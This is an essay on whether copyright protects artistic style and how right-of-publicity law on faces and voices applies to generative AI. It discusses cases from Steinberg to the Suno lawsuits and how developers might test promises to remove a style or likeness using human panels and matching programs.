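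Columbia had copied Steinberg's subject as well as his style, however, so the decision doesn't settle whether copying only the style infringes. Steinberg conceded that other people had published many posters showing other places in the same manner, and the judge treated these as irrelevant. If Columbia's illustrator had drawn four blocks of Moscow from his own sketches and borrowed only Steinberg's line, lettering and bands of colour, the three readings would give different results, although all three are consistent with the decision on the real poster.

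### Style as a technique

The view that style is free for everyone to use goes back to *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had published a book explaining a bookkeeping system, and the Supreme Court held that copyright in the book did not give him the exclusive right to use the system. For that he would have needed a patent, which the government grants only after examining the invention. In an example the Court gave, the author of an illustrated manual on perspective can stop people from copying the manual, but not from drawing in perspective, even if nobody had done so before. The Copyright Act now denies protection to any idea, process, system or method of operation.

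Buccafusco collects the later decisions that apply this principle to artists. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a dispute about statues of children, an Illinois court said that any artist may paint three women in the Cubist manner without infringing Picasso's picture of three women, as long as they don't substantially copy his specific expression. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), a painter complained that an advertising campaign had taken the "core" of her work, overlapping coloured rays. A New York court dismissed the claim because she had to show similarity to a particular painting, and her "core" was only a set of concepts and methods. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), authors who sued over the training of the language model Llama argued that it could mimic their writing styles. The judge answered that "style is not copyrightable—only expression is."

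The best argument for this reading is that copyright in style could hurt artists themselves. Authors Alliance imagines a filmmaker who develops a visual style at one studio, transfers the rights in those films, and then moves to a competitor. If copyright covered the style, the first studio could stop the filmmaker from using it. Hayao Miyazaki had worked in animation for more than twenty years before Studio Ghibli opened in 1985, so a rule that protected "the Ghibli style" might have let one of his earlier employers stop him from developing it.

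The technique reading can also explain *Steinberg*. Even without the sketchy line, the lettering and the coloured bands, the poster repeats invented buildings, an unusual viewpoint and misplaced shadows, which is probably enough for infringement. On this view, Stanton reached the right result but wrote one careless sentence about style, and the imaginary poster of Moscow would be lawful.

*Baker* supports the rule less than it first appears to, though. The Court was discussing methods that people put to practical use, and it distinguished them from pictures "addressed to the taste", whose form is their essence. Linear perspective suits almost any picture. One illustrator's way of drawing faces, filling backgrounds and choosing colours is much more specific, and neither *Baker* nor the later cases explain how specific a manner of painting must be before it counts as expression.

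### Style as a combination of choices

Sobel thinks the slogan "you can't copyright style" is true only if "style" means the unprotected part. The word can refer to a genre such as pointillism, the habits of one artist, or the look of a single picture. Sobel uses it for the cumulative effect of an artist's many choices. Nobody owns watercolour, a low viewpoint or a muted palette, but copyright can protect an original combination of elements that are individually free to use, as the greeting-card case showed. The same should apply to stylistic elements. *Steinberg* is Sobel's leading example, because the judge listed the shared choices one by one and treated the combination as Steinberg's.

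This makes results hard to predict. Judges who break a style into its elements, as one half of the similarity test requires, are likely to find only techniques that anybody may use. When they compare the pictures as a whole, they may see a strong resemblance that they cannot explain. Some judges have admitted the difficulty. In *Mannion v. Coors* (2005), about two photographs of a man in a white T-shirt and heavy jewellery, Judge Lewis Kaplan wrote that an artist's idea is, among other things, "to depict a particular subject in a particular way", which leaves no clear line between idea and expression.

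Judges may also fail to notice some styles, which makes rulings harder to predict. In *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), a wildlife artist had sold the copyright in a painting of cardinals and then painted another pair for someone else. The appeals court found no infringement, reasoning that a realistic picture of a bird has only weak protection because the bird's appearance determines so much of it. It suggested that a painter like Monet would have a stronger claim. Sobel objects that the court confused a realistic style with reality, since no living cardinal is flat, motionless and set against pure white. If other courts follow *Franklin Mint*, a developer would face less legal risk from imitating a realistic illustrator than an impressionist, even if both artists had made equally many choices.

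Generative models make the problem more pressing because they can reproduce a combination of choices that nobody has put into words. In 2022 a Reddit user fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert. Its new images differed from hers in composition but looked similar overall. Sobel asks how a court would treat a generated picture of a princess in an airport in Mengert's style if Mengert had never drawn that subject. A lawyer who compared only the subjects would find no match and miss everything that changed in the picture because Mengert's name was in the prompt.

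Sobel does not claim that such a picture would infringe, or that it should. Sobel aims to describe current law without endorsing it, and criticises some decisions, including *Franklin Mint*. On this account, whether the imaginary poster of Moscow infringed would depend on how many of Steinberg's choices it repeated and on who was judging. A developer can't turn this account into a rule for accepting or rejecting outputs, but it is probably the most accurate of the three about the legal risk. If the Ninth Circuit abolishes its test of overall impression, claims based mainly on style should become harder to win there.

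### Style joined to a subject

Buccafusco, a law professor at Duke University, counts about as many decisions for protecting style as against it and thinks both sides are partly right. An artist's handling of line and colour is a way of expressing something, but at some level of generality it is also a technique that nobody should own. He argues that it is hopeless to look for the exact point at which technique becomes expression. His solution proposes how courts should decide rather than describing how they do.

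He starts from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who rejected the usual division between what a work says (its subject) and how it says it (its style). Goodman pointed out that the choice of subject can be part of a style. If one historian writes about battles and another about social change, they differ in style even if their prose is the same. Poets also differ in style when some write about fragile things and others about enduring ones, and the Dutch painters Vermeer, de Heem and van der Heyden each conveyed domestic life through different subjects.

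Goodman was interested in how a style identifies the author, period or school of a work, and his argument has no direct consequence for copyright. Buccafusco connects it to copyright through *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court held that photographs could be copyrighted and described an author's writings as the means by which ideas in the mind "are given visible expression". He concludes that the protected work is an idea together with the form the author gave it, which he calls the "authorial symbol". In his view, a defendant infringes only by copying both parts to a substantial degree. Sobel cites the same essay by Goodman but doesn't reach this rule.

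Buccafusco's precedent is *Krofft v. McDonald's*, the 1977 case about Mayor McCheese that created the Ninth Circuit's two-part test. The judges worried that a simple similarity test would let the maker of a cheap plaster nude sue the maker of any other, so they required two works to be similar in both their ideas and how they express them. Neither a painting of a nude nor a statue of a horse would infringe the copyright in the plaster nude. Buccafusco reads the painting as the same subject in a different form, and the horse as the same form applied to a different subject. The opinion says that neither would infringe because neither embodies the plaster nude's idea, so his reading reconstructs the case and doesn't quite match its reasoning. He also thinks the court should have ruled for McDonald's, because a giant lizard and a man with a cheeseburger for a head are different subjects.

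His rule is easy to apply to many requests to image generators. Jean-Michel Basquiat never painted the rapper Snoop Dogg, as far as anyone knows, so a generated portrait of Snoop Dogg in Basquiat's style wouldn't infringe. Basquiat did paint his friend Fab 5 Freddy, so a court would have to compare a generated portrait of Freddy with the original. Steinberg would still win against Columbia, because its artist drew almost the same view of New York using similar forms, but he couldn't stop people from drawing Washington or Beijing that way. The imaginary poster of Moscow would be lawful unless Steinberg had drawn that scene too.

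The difficulty is deciding what the subject is. McDonald's admitted taking the idea of a fantasyland full of fanciful characters. The two sets of characters share a subject if it is that fantasyland, but not if it is a lizard. Buccafusco has therefore replaced some of the difficulty of separating idea from expression with the difficulty of describing the subject. This is still progress, because people can usually agree that a painting shows a rapper or a water lily, but they seldom agree about where a technique ends. Abstract art is an exception. A Jackson Pollock painting has no obvious subject, so Buccafusco would compare only the forms, and an abstract painter would have to prove less than a portrait painter.

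### Whole careers and famous names

Buccafusco gives two warnings about protecting style, and both bear on how a developer chooses its reference set. The first is against treating an artist's whole body of work as one copyrighted work. If six people each make one painting, each painting's copyright covers close imitations of it. If one person had made all six and could claim their common style, the claim would also cover pictures that share the style without closely imitating any of the six, including pictures that person never made.

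Ownership of a style then becomes confusing. In *MGM v. American Honda* (1995), the owner of sixteen James Bond films won an order against a car advertisement that was not especially similar to any one of them. But it didn't own two other Bond films, including *Never Say Never Again*, which is in much the same style. *Franklin Mint* raises the same problem, because it is unclear whether the bird painter or the buyer of his copyright would own the way he painted.

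Sobel agrees that the Honda decision was wrong but doesn't think a strict one-work rule would help. Courts already combine works in some cases, as when an appeals court compared a book of trivia questions with 84 episodes of *Seinfeld* taken together. The boundary of a work can also be arbitrary, so the outcome can depend on whether individual works were also published as a collection. Sobel imagines a painter who has sold 500 portraits separately, and a generated portrait that is not substantially similar to any of them. If the painter had also published all 500 in one book, and a user asked for page 501, a jury might compare the same generated portrait with the entire book and find infringement. Sobel assumes that the portrait is similar enough to the book, so the example doesn't show how often this would happen.

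A ninety-minute film at 24 frames a second has about 130,000 frames and is normally a single work. An animation studio like Ghibli can therefore cite far more material within one copyright than a painter who sells canvases one at a time, so a rule against combining works would restrict McKernan more than Ghibli.

Buccafusco also warns against giving famous artists more protection than unknown ones. Stanton described the sketchy line and spiky lettering as Steinberg's hallmarks, which the judge could hardly have known from one magazine cover. But the copyright in a picture shouldn't grow because its maker becomes well known. Courts have also refused to favour famous artists accused of copying. When Andy Warhol's foundation defended his use of a photograph of the singer Prince, a trial judge relied partly on the result being recognisable as a Warhol. The appeals court said that this reasoning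 would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege".

This warning also applies to software. A classifier or a general-purpose AI model is likely to recognise Van Gogh more reliably than an obscure illustrator, because its training data contains more of his work labelled with his name. A test based on whether such a program can name the artist therefore gives famous painters more protection. That may be sensible in a private promise, but it does not follow copyright law as Buccafusco understands it.

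### Proposals to protect more

Some writers want to extend protection because generators can imitate people so cheaply. Nielsen (2025), in *The Protection of "Style" Under Copyright*, a comment in the *Emory Law Journal*, acknowledges that copyright now puts practically no restriction on copying a style with AI. Nielsen proposes a test with three steps:

1. The artist proves that the defendant actually copied from the artist's work.
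2. The court limits the claim to outputs that specifically attempt to replicate the artist's style.
3. The court decides whether the result is substantially similar.

The first and last steps come from ordinary infringement law. The middle step is meant to protect people who produce a similar look unintentionally. Copyright can protect a fictional character across several works. Nielsen borrows from this area of law, and so accepts something close to what Buccafusco warns against.

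For a removal promise, the middle step would make the wording of the request important. A user who types "in the style of Studio Ghibli" is clearly trying to replicate the style, while one who asks for soft colours and hand-painted clouds may not be. If both get the same picture, it might count against the developer only in the first case. An assessor would need to see the prompts as well as the outputs, and decide how to treat users who describe a style in detail to avoid naming it.

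Yi (2026), in *When Style Becomes Substance*, suggests copying the law on buildings. Congress protects the overall form of an architectural design and the arrangement of its elements, but not standard features such as arches. By analogy, Van Gogh could not own swirling brushstrokes or vivid colours but might own his combination of them. The analogy supports less than Yi wants, because architectural copyright covers the design of a particular building and not everything an architect might design in the same manner. It is a good reason to protect the arrangement of *The Starry Night*, but not to stop a model from painting a supermarket as Van Gogh might have done. (Yi also proposes using the right of publicity, which does not depend on the boundary between idea and expression.)

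### What a developer would have to block

Most of the Ghibli-style pictures of 2025 showed users, their families or other subjects from users' own photographs. Comparing these pictures with a frame from the Ghibli film *Kiki's Delivery Service* shows how each reading applies to them. The frame is an aerial view of the film's seaside town with no characters in it. The comparison excludes characters because copyright can protect them in any style, so a wedding picture that included Totoro would raise a separate problem.

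| | Same subject as the film frame | Subject that Ghibli never drew |
|---|---|---|
| **Ghibli's style** | *The same town from the air.* Technique reading: block if it repeats the particular buildings and layout; the style doesn't count. Sobel: block if the whole combination is close enough; the style counts. Buccafusco: block if both form and subject are substantially similar. | *A user's wedding photograph.* Technique reading: allow. Sobel: no general answer; block if it reproduces a protected combination of choices. Buccafusco: allow. |
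| **Different style** | *A charcoal sketch of a seaside town from the air.* All three: allow, unless it closely follows the composition of the frame. | *A charcoal sketch of the wedding.* All three: allow. |

The wedding photograph in Ghibli's style is the output that people argued about. Only Sobel's reading gives a developer any copyright reason to block it, and that reason is just the risk that a court might find a protected combination. Nielsen's proposal would go further, because users asked for Ghibli by name, but the studio would still have to prove substantial similarity.

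Litigation can be expensive even when the claim is weak. Authors Alliance describes a suit by the owner of rights in the film *Blade Runner 2049* over an image that Tesla showed for eleven seconds at a product launch. In the image, a man in a long coat looks at ruins in orange light. In a tentative ruling, the judge let a claim of direct copying go ahead on the theory that someone had fed material from the film into an image generator. A cautious developer might block more than the law requires just to avoid the expense of a suit.

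Anyone would understand a promise to remove "the Ghibli style" to cover the wedding photograph. The promise therefore goes beyond what copyright forbids on the technique reading and on Buccafusco's, and usually on Sobel's too. It can still be reasonable, because an artist may lose commissions to imitations that infringe nothing, or may dislike seeing a familiar style attached to an ugly subject. Foong (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Models and Copyright Infringement*, argues that such harms call for separate regulation based on unfair competition law, with compensation or technical limits on the tools, and that courts should not stretch copyright to cover them. Foong notes that OpenAI appears to have become more cautious about Ghibli-style images soon after the craze for them began.

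If the promise goes further than copyright, its wording has to define the style. The definition should start with the reference set, because even a famous name can be ambiguous. *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya*, which Ghibli released in 2013, looks like a charcoal and watercolour sketch and very little like *Totoro*. *The Castle of Cagliostro*, which Miyazaki directed for another company in 1979, looks much more like the Ghibli films that people were imitating. The parties have to list the films they mean and then describe the combination of choices that makes up the style, such as the drawing of faces, the painted backgrounds and the range of colours. They should state that an output can break the promise even if its subject is new, since copyright law may well permit such an output. They also have to decide which other hand-drawn animation the model must still be able to imitate.

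Finally, the promise has to specify who decides whether an output has the style. Sobel thought the images from the model trained on Hollie Mengert's illustrations shared meaningful similarities with her work. Mengert recognised some of the brush textures, colours and shapes but said the model "isn't actually mimicking my style". A developer who had promised to remove her style, and whose model still produced these images, would have broken the promise in Sobel's judgement but not in Mengert's.

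## The case for recognisability, the legal test for faces and voices

Sobel and Hollie Mengert disagreed about whether a model had reproduced Mengert's style, and nobody could prove either of them wrong. If the model had drawn Mengert's face instead, her friends could have said whether each picture showed her, and they would probably have agreed about most of them.

The best reason to test promises about faces and voices by recognisability is that ordinary people can judge it. Someone asked whom a picture or recording refers to doesn't have to separate protected elements from free ones or give reasons. People recognise friends and famous singers without knowing how they do it, so they are better qualified for this task than for deciding what a tattooist took from a photograph. A developer can show outputs to a panel and count how many people identify the performer. The count also measures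 what performers care about, because a singer who asks a developer to remove her voice worries that listeners will think they are hearing her, whatever the model copied.

Courts already accept recognition as evidence. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), a man had recognised his wife and young daughter in a magazine advertisement for a cellulite treatment. The photograph showed them from behind, bathing naked in a stream. Although it didn't show their faces, New York's highest court held that a jury could find them identifiable from features such as their hair, build and posture.

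### A right that began with a flour poster

The United States has no federal right of publicity, so people sue under state statutes or under common law, the rules that judges develop case by case (Beebe, 2016, *Trademark Law*). By one count, 35 states recognised the right in 2020 (cited in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining right of publicity*). The NO FAKES bill in Congress would create a federal right covering digital replicas.

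The right of publicity began with the case of Abigail Roberson, who wasn't famous and whose portrait had appeared without her consent on 25,000 posters for a brand of flour. New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902. After a public outcry, the state passed a law the next year that still requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, portrait, picture or voice for advertising or trade. Judge Jerome Frank gave the right its present name in 1953, in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over photographs of baseball players. He had earlier distinguished copying from improper taking in the Cole Porter case.

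Lawyers still disagree about what the right is for. Some think it should only prevent false endorsements, while others think it should let people control how the world sees them, or own the fame they worked for. This disagreement affects what a removal promise should cover. A performer who worries only about false endorsements might accept a picture that everyone knows is fake, but one who wants control over their own face would not.

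California protects identity under both common law and a statute. Under common law, plaintiffs must show that the defendant used their identity to its own advantage without their consent, and that this harmed them. The statute, Civil Code section 3344, covers anyone who knowingly uses another person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising without consent. A person is "readily identifiable" in a photograph under the statute if someone viewing it "with the naked eye can reasonably determine" that it shows the person complaining.

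This definition could be given to a panel as instructions almost unchanged. Panelists would need only an ordinary look, not forensic analysis, and the person wouldn't have to be famous, because the viewer only has to match the picture with the person complaining. But the definition applies only to photographs and video "of any person". Nobody poses for a generated picture, so it would more naturally count as a "likeness", which the statute doesn't define.

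Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is clearer about generated voices. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether actual or simulated, so a clone counts if people can tell whose voice it imitates. According to Rijo, the Act also covers companies that distribute technology whose primary purpose is to reproduce an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission. The developer of a general-purpose music generator would presumably argue that its product has a different primary purpose.

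### How far identity reaches

In 1983 Christian Dior advertised its clothes with photographs of a fictional wedding and its celebrity guests. Jacqueline Onassis, President Kennedy's widow, didn't appear in advertisements, so the campaign used Barbara Reynolds, a secretary who looked like her. In *Onassis v. Christian Dior* (1984), a New York judge ordered Dior to stop. He held that a photograph of Reynolds, made up to pass for Onassis, could count as Onassis's "portrait or picture" under the state's law. Reynolds didn't have to change her appearance, but she couldn't use it to pose as Onassis in an advertisement.

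Courts reached the same result for voices. Bette Midler had refused to sing in a Ford commercial, so Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit rejected Midler's claim under section 3344, because the voice in the commercial belonged to somebody else and "likeness" means a visual image. It allowed her common-law claim, but limited the ruling to cases where an advertiser deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

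*Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) is the most useful voice case for writing a criterion. A Doritos commercial had used an imitator of Tom Waits, a singer with a famously rough voice. The trial judge told the jury that the imitation had to be good enough for people who knew Waits's voice to believe he was singing. Reminding them of Waits or sounding similar in style was not enough. The jury awarded him more than $2 million, and the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the award.

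People can also recognise someone from an object or a phrase. In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds* (1974), a cigarette commercial used a photograph of a racing driver in his car. His features weren't visible and the advertiser had changed the car's number, but racing fans could still tell whose car it was from its distinctive decoration. The Ninth Circuit let a jury decide the claim. In *Carson v. Here's Johnny Portable Toilets* (1983), another appeals court ruled for the television host Johnny Carson against a company that had named its toilets after the phrase used to introduce him every night.

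The broadest of these decisions concerned Vanna White, who turned the letters on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Samsung had advertised video recorders with a picture of a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside the show's letter board, captioned "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Goodwin (1992), in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*, agreed with the trial court that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344. But the opinion held that the common-law right protected her identity however an advertiser evoked it, reasoning that if the law listed nine forbidden methods, a clever advertiser would find a tenth. A jury could therefore hear her common-law claim.

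The opinion illustrates recognition with a hypothetical bald robot with dark skin, wearing Air Jordan shoes and a red uniform with the number 23, dunking a basketball with its tongue out. Each feature means little by itself, but any basketball fan who saw them together would think of Michael Jordan. A recognisability test counts every feature that helps people identify him, including those nobody can own. Copyright's filtration step would instead remove the bald head, the uniform and the idea of the dunk, and might leave nothing to compare.

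### Taking away the letter board

When the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the White case before a larger group of judges, Judge Alex Kozinski dissented, complaining that "it's now a tort for advertisers to remind the public of a celebrity." His best argument is that viewers thought of White because of the letter board. Millions of women are blonde and wear jewellery, he wrote, so nobody would think of her without the board. A monkey in a wig and gown beside it would bring her to mind just as well as the robot did. He concluded that the majority had given White an exclusive right in her job, and that by the same logic Neil Armstrong could object to any commercial in which an astronaut steps onto the moon.

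Kozinski's worry, applied to a promise to remove a likeness, is that the model would lose too much. A model that produced nothing that reminded people of Vanna White could not generate images of blonde women beside letter boards, whatever their faces looked like.

His thought experiment also suggests a practical check. Assessors can look at each output twice, once complete and once with the background and props hidden. If they can still name White from the face and figure, the model has produced a likeness of her, but if they can name her only when they see the board, it has produced a picture of her role. The parties can decide in advance whether a picture of the role breaks the promise, though it shouldn't break most promises about a face.

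Yi wants to extend identity to artistic style, arguing that if a robot can evoke White without her face, a painting can evoke a painter without the painter's name. The right of publicity could then protect styles that copyright leaves free to copy. This would help Kelly McKernan, whose collectors might recognise the style at once. But the White decision is weaker support than Yi suggests, because the court only sent the claim to a jury and didn't hold that the robot infringed. Courts have also distinguished a voice from a singing style, and Kozinski cites *Waits* for the point that copying a singing style does not violate the right of publicity. A collector who thinks of McKernan on seeing a generated painting is in much the same position as a listener whom a gravelly voice reminds of Waits.

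### When a recognisable picture is lawful

A picture is not unlawful just because someone in it is recognisable. The First Amendment protects newspapers, biographies and satire, which depend on recognisable people. California balances free speech against the right of publicity mainly through the transformative-use defence, which its supreme court created in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Gary Saderup had drawn the comedians the Three Stooges and sold the drawing on T-shirts and lithographs. The court asked whether he had added enough creative material to make the work more than a celebrity likeness. It decided he had not, although it praised his skill.

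Beebe reprints a later opinion that draws five considerations from the decision:

1. Whether the likeness is raw material for an original work or is essentially the whole of it.
2. Whether the work mainly expresses something of the artist's own, which depends partly on why people would buy it.
3. Whether imitation or creative additions make up more of the work.
4. In close cases, whether the work's market value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame.
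5. Whether the artist's skill clearly serves the aim of making a conventional portrait that exploits that fame.

Two later cases show how much transformation is enough. The publisher of a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains won on this defence. The publisher of the video game *Band Hero* lost because the game's figures of the band No Doubt looked like the real members and performed rock songs, as the real members do. Players could have the figures perform in outer space, but this did not change the result.

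In *Keller* (2013), the Ninth Circuit applied the defence to a college football game by Electronic Arts. The game's quarterback for Arizona State University had the same jersey number, height, weight, hair, home state and style of play as the real one, Sam Keller. Electronic Arts had left out the players' names, but users could upload them. The court refused to throw out Keller's claim because the game showed him doing what he was known for in the place where he did it. One judge dissented, pointing out that the game contained a huge number of players, few of them well known, and that users could change how they looked.

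Someone who sees only a model's outputs cannot apply this defence. The half-worm villains are visibly transformed, but a picture doesn't show why a customer would buy it, how much of its price depends on a celebrity's fame, or whether the celebrity consented. No Doubt had licensed its likeness for *Band Hero* and objected only to uses beyond the licence, such as having its members sing other people's songs. Under section 3344, the same portrait of a senator might need consent on a coffee mug but not in a news report, and the model produces the portrait before anyone has decided where to use it.

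The parties can get round this by having the promise cover all recognisable outputs, whether or not the use would be lawful. That makes the criterion easy to apply but much stricter than the law. It would forbid every successful caricature, since a caricature fails unless people recognise its target. This may not matter for a private person, but for a politician it would suppress the kind of speech that the First Amendment protects most strongly. The promise should therefore allow obvious caricature, and the panel should record whether an output qualifies.

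### Cloned voices in court

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, say they made recordings for clients they met on a freelancing website, who assured them the recordings were for limited purposes such as research. They allege that Lovo, a company that sells AI-generated speech, then offered clones of their voices to its customers under invented names. Lehrman discovered this when he heard what sounded like his voice on a podcast.

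In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed the two actors' trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright in a recording doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates it. But he allowed their claims under New York's publicity law, and held that "voice" in that law can include a digital clone. He was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so he assumed the actors' account was true. The decision still matters for promises to remove a voice from a model, because few people could name either actor. The *Midler* rule, which requires a widely known voice, would probably not have helped them.

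In August 2026 the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three others brought a proposed class action in federal court in Massachusetts against Suno, which generates songs from text prompts. They are suing under state publicity laws and an Illinois law on biometric data, and make no copyright claim. Their examples include "Paper Bell", an AI-generated song in Isbell's style, according to ROMBO Magazine's *Jason Isbell, Other Musicians Sue Suno for Training AI on Artist Identities* (2026).

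Suno asked the court to dismiss the case in early November. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that the company compared naming an artist in a prompt to a producer asking a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". Suno also said that its software replaces artists' names with descriptions, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". The plaintiffs answer that users can bypass this filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name. Suno argues more broadly that Congress chose not to protect style, and that states can't bring such protection back under another name.

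The court hasn't decided any of this. On November 24 the plaintiffs filed a new complaint that added sixteen artists and Suno's latest model, v6, which the company says it trained only on licensed music. The next day Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of" the new complaint. The ruling was procedural, as The Tokyo Ticker (2026) notes in *Your voice is not a genre*, although Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, credits the judge with keeping the case alive. The motion had addressed the old complaint, and Suno can make the same arguments against the new one.

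The evidence in the new allegations varies widely in strength. When users typed "Franz Nicolay", v6 allegedly produced folk-punk with an accordion, and for "Willie Colón" it allegedly produced salsa with trombones and put Colón's name in the lyrics. Lyrics that name Colón plainly refer to him, but an accordion doesn't identify Nicolay unless listeners who know his work hear something more specific in the song. A panel of his fans could test this. The developer would generate some songs from his name and others from the matching genre description, then play them all unlabelled. If the fans named Nicolay equally often for both sets, typing his name would have added nothing they could recognise.

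The owners of Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno in California on November 6, 2026, under copyright law and Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Henderson (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* that they submitted nearly 50 recorded examples, and that Suno says it does not allow prompts for specific artists. Eminem's rights owners filed a separate suit, according to Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*. Presley died in 1977, but protection after death can last indefinitely in Tennessee, while in Virginia it ends after 20 years.

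The wording of the panel's question also matters most for Presley, because so many people imitate him for a living. A listener who hears a generated song might say "that's someone doing Elvis", recognising the reference without believing that Presley is singing. That would not be enough under the instruction in *Waits*, but it might be under Tennessee's definition, which expressly includes simulations. A panel therefore needs two questions, one about whose voice it is and one about whom the singer is imitating, and whoever makes the promise has to state which answer counts.

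Courts abroad are moving in a similar direction. On September 30, 2026, the Tokyo District Court held that using someone's voice without permission to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights, which The Tokyo Ticker describes as a first for Japan. A well-known anime voice actor had sued TikTok's operator over more than 180 videos that used a clone of his voice. He lost because the videos were already gone, and the court did not decide whether they had infringed his rights.

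A dispute over the film *Avatar* shows how a recognisability test may fail to give a person what they want. The actress Q'orianka Kilcher sued Disney and the director James Cameron, accusing them of using her face to create the film's main character. Law360's *Disney, Cameron Beat Actress' 'Avatar' Likeness Suit, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2026 but allowed her to amend it. A designer can start from a real face and change it until audiences no longer recognise the person. The finished character would then meet a criterion based on recognition, even if the designer admitted where the face came from. Someone who objects to any use of their photographs needs a promise of data removal.

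### Matching programs and people who know the face

Engineers would rather test recognisability with a program than with a panel. A face-matching program turns each face into a list of numbers, such that different photographs of one person usually get similar lists, and reports how similar two lists are. To set a threshold, its developer runs it on many pairs of photographs of different people and picks a score that only, say, one pair in 10,000 exceeds. Programs that verify speakers work much the same way with voices. Unlike the celebrity detector that researchers use to test concept erasure, these programs can work from a few reference photographs or recordings of anyone, famous or not. They are also cheap enough to run on every output in a large test.

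Such a threshold reflects how rarely the program scores two strangers as that similar, not how many of a person's friends would recognise a generated picture with the same score. Friends could still recognise the person in a picture that falls just below the threshold, especially if the developer has tuned the model against the program. Face-matching programs also usually crop a picture to the face before comparing it, so they would have found nothing to match in the photograph of the mother and daughter bathing.

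People recognise others by their hair, posture and clothes as well as their faces, but they do well only with people they know. In *Variability in Photos of the Same Face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) asked volunteers to sort 40 photographs into piles, one for each person. The photographs showed only two women, both Dutch celebrities. British volunteers, who didn't know them, made seven or eight piles on average because they mistook different photographs of the same woman for different people. Dutch volunteers who knew the women had little trouble sorting the photographs into two piles.

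If a panel of strangers doesn't recognise a person in a model's outputs, the developer can't conclude that the likeness is gone, because the strangers might also fail to match two real photographs of that person.

Strangers seem to make the opposite error with voices, at least when the clone is good. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners pairs of recordings of people they didn't know. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. This is useful evidence that cloning works, but these listeners could compare the two recordings directly, while someone who hears a podcast in a car has to rely on memory.

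It makes sense to use a program to screen outputs and a panel of people who know the person to make the final judgement. The program can sort thousands of outputs by score, and the panel can then judge a sample from every part of the range, including outputs that score as safe. If the panel recognises the person in the supposedly safe outputs, the threshold is too lenient.

### A criterion for a singer and a voice actor

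Suppose a developer promises Bette Midler that its service will no longer produce her face or singing voice, and promises Paul Lehrman the same for his speaking voice. Recognisability can be the test for both promises, but the panels judging it would have to differ.

| Element | Bette Midler | Paul Lehrman |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Her face, and her voice as distinct from her style of singing | His speaking voice, whatever name the service gives it |
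| Prompts tried | Her name, misspellings, song titles, descriptions, and requests that mention nobody | His name, descriptions, uploaded samples, and every ready-made voice on the menu |
| Reference set | Photographs and recordings from each decade of her career | Recordings in several tones, such as narration and advertising |
| Assessor | People who know her work, answering without a list of names | Colleagues, clients and relatives, who hear his voice mixed with others |
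| Threshold | An agreed share of the panel identifies her in an output | The same, with a smaller panel |
| Tolerated failure rate | An agreed share of outputs may cross the threshold | The same |
| Near neighbours | Other singers with big, warm voices; women who resemble her | Other American narrators of similar age and pitch |

The law helps specify the target and, to some extent, the assessor. Section 3344 describes a viewer who looks with the naked eye, and the jury in *Waits* had to consider people who already knew the voice. Neither provides a numerical threshold. The parties need two: the share of viewers who must recognise Midler in a picture for it to count, and the share of pictures that may count. A promise that she will be "recognisable in less than 5 per cent of outputs" is incomplete because it gives only the second.

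Lehrman's panel is harder to assemble. He may be able to find only a dozen people who know his voice well, and they will probably want him to win. Hiding which recordings come from the model and including other narrators would limit this bias. His lack of fame is no reason to give him a weaker promise. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal court in California let ordinary users sue over advertisements that showed their names and pictures to their friends, because an endorsement from a friend has commercial value too.

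Names can bias either test. If assessors see the prompt "Bette Midler", a caption, or a file called "midler_07", many will say they recognise her in a picture of any woman with curly red hair. Assessors should see and hear outputs without the prompt, caption or filename. If the model itself writes the name into a picture or lyric, as Suno's model allegedly did with Colón's name, the developer should record that as a separate kind of failure, because it is evidence about the name, not the face or voice.

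Look-alikes are the remaining difficulty. A generated face that most of the panel takes for Midler counts against the developer even if some unknown woman looks exactly the same, just as the photograph of Barbara Reynolds counted against Dior. But a woman who resembles Midler should be able to upload her own photograph and get her own portrait back, so the promise needs an exception for her. Removal can also harm other performers. Kozinski searched a news database for stories about the actor Christian Slater and found that 26 of 54 discussed his resemblance to Jack Nicholson. A developer that removes Nicholson's face should check that its model can still draw Slater.

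## The case for expert witnesses and human panels

The panels proposed for Bette Midler's face and Paul Lehrman's voice would do work that American courts have long given to witnesses and jurors. Judges have never precisely defined "substantially similar" or "readily identifiable", but they have a procedure for deciding whether a case meets these standards. Each side names its experts and discloses their reasoning, the judge excludes testimony based on methods that look unreliable, the lawyers cross-examine the remaining experts, and the jurors vote on a written question.

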